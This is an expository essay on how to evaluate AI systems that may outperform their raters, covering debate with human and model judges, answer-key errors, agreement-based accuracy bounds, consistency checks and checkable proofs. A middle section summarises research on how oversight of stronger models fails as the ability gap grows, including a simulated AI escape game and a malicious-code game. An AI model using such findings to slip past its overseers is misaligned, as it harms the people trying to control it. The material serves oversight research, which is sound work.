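If debate worked with model judges, developers could use it in training without paying people to read millions of arguments. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight models, with these results when the judges had no special instructions about what to believe:

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
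| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The order of the arguments badly biased the small models' verdicts. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Presenting each debate in both orders reveals this bias without removing it.

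The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, to imitate people who start out mistaken. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly if its assigned belief was true (91% to 93%) and fell if it was false (13% to 8%). Human judges who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models were told to answer from their assigned perspective, which may partly explain why they didn't change their answers more.

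Debate shows a judge both sides of a question and lets each side answer the other, and experiments with model judges can also separate these two effects. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer without rebuttals. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time after a single consultancy, 62.0% after a double one and 65.7% after a debate. On easy questions, they were right 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5% of the time. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides, and one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn ones. A rater who cannot arrange a debate might get much of the benefit by asking a model for the best case for each possible answer.

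### As the gap in ability grows

Each of these experiments tested only one or a few fixed gaps between debaters and judges. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from getting past it. No people took part. In the debate game, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis.

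The researchers gave each model an Elo score in each role. Elo scores come from chess and turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

where *E*_G and *E*_H are the scores of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. With equal scores the Guard wins half the time. If it is 200 points behind, it wins 24% of the time, at 400 points 9%, and at 800 points 1%.

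How quickly oversight fails thus depends on how much general ability improves skill at each role. The researchers measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies. These scores are imperfect for the same reasons that raters' verdicts are. In a game about hiding malicious code, general ability improved models' skill as attackers more than their skill as overseers. In debates on a test of common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at winning with wrong answers. If that also holds for human judges, their accuracy would not fall as debaters improve, but it would not rise either, because people's abilities stay roughly the same.

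Engels and colleagues then analyzed the chain the forum commenter had in mind, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply, and splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only up to a point. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

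With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a party game about finding a hidden killer, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The rates were lower for larger gaps. Some of debate's lead probably comes from the format, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. These figures extrapolate from simple games between models that are now old, so they are a better guide to the general pattern than to any real system. Even so, an overseer who fails about half the time in the most favourable game is not reliable.

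### What a verdict on one question leaves open

Every human debate experiment described here scored judges on whether they picked the right answer. None reported asking the judges whether the debaters knew more than them. A debate is poorly suited to answering that question, because one of the two copies of the model always defends a wrong answer. Even a judge who decided every case correctly would see the model lose as often as it won, and would not learn how often it is right when it chooses its own answer.

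To estimate a model's accuracy, a developer could let it choose an answer, have a second copy argue for the alternative, and count how often judges uphold the model's choice. Suppose the judges are right 58.6% of the time whichever side is true, as in the pooled results from Carro and colleagues. They would uphold 58.6% of the model's right answers and 41.4% of its wrong ones, so a model that is right 95% of the time would win 57.7% of its debates, and one that is right half the time would win 50%. After 100 debates, the margin of error on the better model's estimated accuracy would be about plus or minus 56 points. Reducing it to 6 points would take about 10,000 debates, and even then the estimate would be sound only if the better model were no more persuasive when it was wrong.

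## How superiority can be established without a trusted answer key

Even mathematics tests can contain many errors, although they ought to have the most trustworthy answer keys because a mathematical answer is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

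Early checks missed most of the errors in Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. When experts rechecked a random sample of the original problems, Epoch reported errors in only about one in twenty. By May 2026, a review assisted by AI systems had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to an update to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but had people review the problems thoroughly before it published new scores.

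An audit of the FrontierMath benchmark fixed errors in 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts by the news aggregator backlist. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect machine would have scored only 58% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, since an error in a problem's wording doesn't always change the answer. The summary also reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. A faulty answer key can therefore rank machines fairly well and still understate how good they all are.

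AI systems that help check an answer key can also miss errors. The Decoder's *AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes a test with 99 problems that contain contradictions or have no clear answer. Every model recognised fewer than half of them as flawed. The models were trying to solve the problems, and a model told to look for errors might do better. But a corrected key may still contain mistakes, especially where the models make the same mistake as the problem's author.

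### A ceiling for people and a floor for the machine

Xu and colleagues show how to compare a machine with human annotators when nobody has trusted answers. From the answers that the annotators and the machine give to the same questions, they calculate an upper bound, *U*, on the annotators' average true accuracy and a lower bound, *L*, on the machine's. If *L* is higher than *U*, the machine is more accurate than the average annotator.

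The ceiling rests on the fact that two people who are both right must agree. Suppose Anna is right with probability *a* and Ben with probability *b*. Assume also that Ben is at least as likely to be right on the questions Anna gets right as he is overall, which is natural if some questions are easier than others. Then

agreement ≥ P(both right) ≥ *a*·*b*.

If two raters are equally accurate, their accuracy can't exceed the square root of the rate at which they agree. For example, if they agree 82% of the time, each is right at most 90.6% of the time.

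For a group of *K* people, the same inequality holds for every pair. It also holds when a person is paired with himself, because he always agrees with himself. Averaged over all *K*² pairs, the products of two accuracies equal the square of the average accuracy, so

average accuracy ≤ *U* = √(average agreement over all pairs).

This ceiling is higher than it needs to be because it counts each person's agreement with themselves. With five people, these self-pairs are a fifth of all pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower ceiling without them, which they call approximate because their proof doesn't cover it. A little algebra shows that, without the self-pairs, the square of the average accuracy can exceed the average agreement by at most *s*²/*K*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the people's accuracies and *K* is the number of people. For five people with a standard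 deviation of 5 points, this would raise a ceiling of 87.9% by only 0.03 points.

For the floor, Xu and colleagues compare the machine with the people's pooled answer, such as their majority vote. The machine can match the pooled answer by being right when the pool is right, or by repeating the pool's mistake:

agreement = P(both right) + P(machine repeats the pool's mistake).

The machine's true accuracy is

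true accuracy = P(both right) + P(machine right, pool wrong).

Now assume that on questions the pool gets wrong, the machine is right at least as often as it repeats the pool's mistake. Its true accuracy is then at least *L*, its rate of agreement with the pool. Under this assumption, the ordinary score against a majority-vote key is a cautious estimate of the machine's accuracy.

Pooling several people's answers helps. The perfect machine described earlier scored 90% against Anna's answers alone, just below the ceiling of 90.6%, so it would not have passed. Against the majority vote of three people like Anna, it would score 97.2% and pass easily.

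### The certificate for language inference

Xu and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a test in which people and machines decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people labelled each of its 10,000 test items, and the approximate ceiling on their average accuracy was 87.9%. The language model SemBERT matched their pooled answer on 91.9% of the items, four percentage points above that ceiling.

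Both numbers come from a sample of questions, so the method has to allow for chance. Xu and colleagues let the squared ceiling be wrong by an amount *t*ᵤ and the floor by an amount *t*ₗ, chosen so that the two only just meet:

*L* − *t*ₗ = √(*U*² + *t*ᵤ).

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives

confidence = 1 − exp(−2*N·t*ᵤ²) − exp(−2*N·t*ₗ²),

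where *N* is the number of questions. The simplest way to choose the two amounts is to set *t*ᵤ to half the margin between *L* and *U*. For SNLI this is 0.02, which leaves about 0.0287 for *t*ₗ. With the same margin and fewer questions, the confidence falls quickly:

| Questions | Chance allowed for error in the ceiling | Chance allowed for error in the floor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 | 0.9997 |
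| 1,000 | 0.449 | 0.193 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.923 | 0.848 | no certificate |

A study with 100 questions could confirm only a very large lead. If the agreement among people implied that their accuracy was at most 70%, the machine would have to match the pooled answer about 93% of the time to establish its superiority with a confidence of 0.95.

The confidence of 0.9997 depends on the approximate ceiling. With 0.904, the ceiling that Xu and colleagues fully proved, the same rule gives only 0.58. Using the approximate ceiling is defensible, because the algebra above suggests it is almost exact unless the annotators differ enormously in ability.

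The method was less decisive on a test of whether sentences express positive or negative feeling. On the two-category version, with 1,821 items, the best model reached 0.971 against a ceiling of 0.939, but the half-margin rule gave a confidence of 0.47. On the five-category version, the best model reached 0.591 against a ceiling of 0.660. That doesn't show the model was worse than people, because its true accuracy could have been well above the floor.

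A certificate also compares the model only with the average annotator. SemBERT might still have been less accurate than the five annotators' combined vote or than a careful linguist.

### How a worse machine can pass

Suppose half the questions on a yes/no test are easy, and everyone gets them right. The other half contain a common trap, and each person independently gets them right 40% of the time, so people average 70% on the test. Two people always agree on the easy questions and agree on 52% of the trap questions (0.4² + 0.6²), so they agree 76% of the time. With a large panel, *U* is about √0.76, or 0.87.

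Suppose a machine copies the majority vote of 101 such people. Since most people fall into the trap, the majority is right on only about 2% of the trap questions, and the machine's true accuracy is about 51%. It matches the majority every time, so *L* is 1. With 1,000 questions, the half-margin rule certifies with a confidence of 0.9997 that the machine is better than the average person, even though it is 19 percentage points less accurate. Adding more questions would raise that confidence further.

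The ceiling holds in this example. As the proof requires, a person is right more often when another person is right (83%) than overall (70%), and the true average of 70% is well below the ceiling of 87%. But the assumption behind the floor fails, because whenever the panel is wrong, the machine makes the same mistake.

On a yes/no test, the assumption fails if the machine repeats more than half of the panel's mistakes. A machine trained on people's labels might well do so.

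Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on their colour and shape tasks, where they knew the right answers. Both models were right on every colour image where the pooled answer was wrong. On the shape images where it was wrong, the weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. These percentages fit 11 and 17 out of 19 images, and 11 out of 19 is hardly different from a coin toss. The models had also trained on computer-generated images with known contents, so they had little opportunity to learn people's mistakes. Models trained on people's labels, as those for SNLI were, are a harder test of the assumption.

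The researchers advise anyone using the method to collect a small set of trusted answers as a check. Only questions the panel gets wrong are useful for this. If the panel is wrong 5% of the time, a set of 200 would include about ten such questions.

The machine's true accuracy also has a lower bound that requires no assumption about the machine. The machine can match a wrong panel answer only on items the panel got wrong, so its true accuracy is at least *L* minus the panel's error rate. This bound puts SemBERT above the ceiling of 0.879 only if the five annotators' pooled answer was wrong on less than 4% of the items, and nobody can tell from agreement alone whether it was.

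### Working out error rates from patterns of agreement

Statisticians studying medical diagnosis faced the same problem, because doctors often have no definitive test to check their judgements against. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together. A simple version starts with the majority vote as a provisional key. It scores every rater against that key, then recalculates the most probable answers, giving more weight to the raters who scored well. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

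Three raters and a little algebra show how this can work without a key. Suppose they answer yes/no questions, make independent errors, and are as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. Write each rater's accuracy as ½ + *d*, so that *d* measures how much better than guessing the rater is. Two raters then agree with probability

½ + 2*d*₁*d*₂.

Let *c*₁₂ be the amount by which the agreement between raters 1 and 2 exceeds one half, and likewise for the other pairs. The first rater's accuracy follows from

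*d*₁² = *c*₁₂·*c*₁₃ ÷ (2*c*₂₃).

One of the raters can be a machine. If it agrees with one person 74% of the time and with another 66%, while the two people agree with each other 62% of the time, then *d*₁² is 0.24 × 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 0.16. The machine's *d* is 0.4, so it is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives the two people accuracies of 80% and 70%, so the machine surpasses both. The square root could also be negative, which would make all three raters worse than guessing, and ruling that out requires other knowledge.

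The hard part is making sure that the errors are independent. In the example with the trap questions, two people agree 76% of the time, and the copying machine agrees with each of them about 80% of the time. The formula estimates the people's accuracy at 86% and the machine's at 92%, but the true figures are 70% and about 50%. Because it counts shared mistakes as shared knowledge, it wrongly ranks the machine above the people, as the certificate does.

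Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate both tests' accuracy without a trusted answer key, if they are used on two populations with different rates of disease. There are six unknowns: the disease rate in each population and, for each test, how often it detects the disease and how often it correctly gives healthy people a negative result. Each population has four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so it supplies three independent numbers. The two populations together supply six, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

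A developer could use a person and an AI judge as the two tests, and answers from a model that makes many mistakes and a model that makes few as the two populations. The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates on both models' answers and that the judges' errors are independent. The persuasive machine in the earlier example would violate the first assumption, because raters accepted far more of its wrong answers than they did of the plain machine's. Because the method uses six numbers to estimate six unknowns, no data are left over to check the assumptions.

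### What a weaker judge can save

A developer can supplement a few hundred trusted labels from experts with thousands from a cheaper judge, such as a language model or a group of crowd workers. The developer uses the answers that both have judged to measure the cheaper judge's average bias, then subtracts it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this saves little when the judge is no better than the system it judges. Even with unlimited cheap judgements, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

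The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The cheap judgements increase the effective number of trusted labels by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers, then ρ² can't exceed one half and the factor is at most 2.

Suppose, for example, that a machine is right on 95 of 100 answers and the judge is wrong about five of them. At best, the judge flags all five of the machine's mistakes and wrongly flags five right answers. Half of its ten flags are then false, so someone still has to find out which half. The factor in this case is 1.9.

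If a machine is right 95% of the time on yes/no questions, a developer needs about 456 trusted labels to measure its accuracy to within two percentage points. Adding a judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the machine's, reduces this to about 341.

Dorner and colleagues also show what can happen if the developer skips the trusted labels. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. Two better machines get the same 80 right. Machine A also gets 5 of the remaining 20 right, and machine B gets 15 of them.

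| | Right answers | Matches with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 85 | 95 |
| Machine B | 95 | 85 |

Every extra right answer is on a question the judge gets wrong, so it counts as a mismatch, and the ranking is reversed. In a real test with MMLU questions, Dorner and colleagues used a model with 79% accuracy to judge the ten best models of mid-2024. The ranking changed considerably but did not fully reverse.

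In the experiments, using a model as a judge could reduce the number of trusted labels needed by less than half, except when a strong model judged a considerably weaker one. The models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on how recent they are. It allows larger reductions on tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the machine could in principle make each trusted label as useful as up to twenty without the judge.

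The theorem covers only unbiased methods, and some researchers accept a little bias to reduce random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, and uses trusted labels to restrict those error rates to plausible ranges. Its estimates had an average squared error up to about 9% lower than those of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when it analysed answers separately by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when trusted labels were scarce, but they don't come close to removing the need for those labels.

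Developers also cannot safely remove a judge's apparent biases without trusted labels. AI judges tend to favour long answers, but correcting for length does not always help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that on a set of machine-written summaries, people also gave longer ones higher scores, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. The correction helped on another test, where length was unrelated to quality.

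### Catching a machine in a contradiction

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers contradict each other, as some participants in the 2022 experiment did. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They find questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in that way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, then to be consistent it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

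Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings of each position and its transformed versions. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Leela badly misjudged at least one version of each of those 180, and someone who has just learned the rules can tell this from the mismatched ratings.

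Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they deliberately searched for them. Giving Leela eight times as much search before each rating reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also found that GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, and that GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. Those language models are several generations old, but the method works on any model.

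Contradictions also limit how accurate a machine can be. Suppose a developer asks a set of yes/no questions in two equivalent wordings, and the machine gives contradictory answers to 10% of them. In each contradiction exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so the machine's accuracy over all its answers is at most 95%. If people are known to score above 95% on these questions, the machine has not surpassed them.

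Passing consistency checks, however many, doesn't establish a minimum accuracy. A machine that always makes the same mistake is perfectly consistent, as is a forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance. Failing the checks doesn't show that people are better, either. The chess engine Leela rates some positions inconsistently and still plays far better than any person, and people asked to rate 200,000 positions would surely be inconsistent more often. To compare the two, researchers would have to give people the same checks.

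### Games and forecasts

Leela's wins clearly establish its strength, but they don't show that every move it makes is sound. In a position from one master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Wins against ordinary opponents also don't show that a program can beat unusual ones. Fluri and colleagues cite several studies in which simple strategies designed to exploit Go programs defeated them.

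Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so the outcome serves as the answer key. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower average score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe.

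Anyone can now score the forecast about the 2026 World Cup that Fluri and colleagues used as an example in 2023. But one tournament gives little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens. Suppose each event in a set of unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening, and a machine forecasts 70% while a person forecasts 60%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22, where lower is better. It would take about 660 such events to have an 80% chance of showing that the machine is better.

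The machine and the people also have to answer the same questions on the same day, or whoever answers later has an advantage. Even then, the score doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, and it covers only questions that events will settle soon enough to be useful.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be wrong in one line out of thousands, so proofs are hard to rate. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, and expert reviewers found two of them correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also entered a model it was still training and believed at least six of its proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least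 one of those.

Experts can find it hard to say whether a proof passes. Paid specialists who spent two days at Harvard grading AI proofs for a challenge accepted those with minor, easily fixed flaws, as journals do. Scientific American reports that some answers were on the edge of this "somewhat murky threshold".

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes most of this uncertainty. A short, well-tested program checks that every step follows from the ones before, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the author is or whether any reader could have found the proof. Lean needs no answer key, unlike FrontierMath, where a program compares the model's answer with the one on record.

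In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, only some of them with Lean proofs. It withdrew three a day later because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and the other two depended on it, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

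Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but that doesn't mean the rest are 99.6% reliable, because nobody could have read them all in a day. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 in his own field and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs before the others.

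Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless translation of a famous problem can therefore be easy to prove and have little to do with the original. Comparing a short statement with the original problem is much easier than checking a long proof, but the person comparing them has to understand both.

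A checked proof of an open problem also shows that the machine has done something nobody had managed before. Epoch AI tests models on unsolved problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October 2026, people or machines had solved 17 of the problems. All the solutions appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. But a problem may have stayed open for decades because it defeated good mathematicians or because few had looked at it, so how impressive a solution is depends on how many people had tried.

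The solved problems are also little evidence of how often the machine fails. thezvi reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of related results. A mathematician who published 372 new results would be extraordinary, but nobody can compare success rates, because no group of mathematicians has spent three hours on each of the same 4,000 problems.

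Whether a proven result matters is still a question for raters. Of the 30 manuscripts Buzzard examined, he considered seven relevant.
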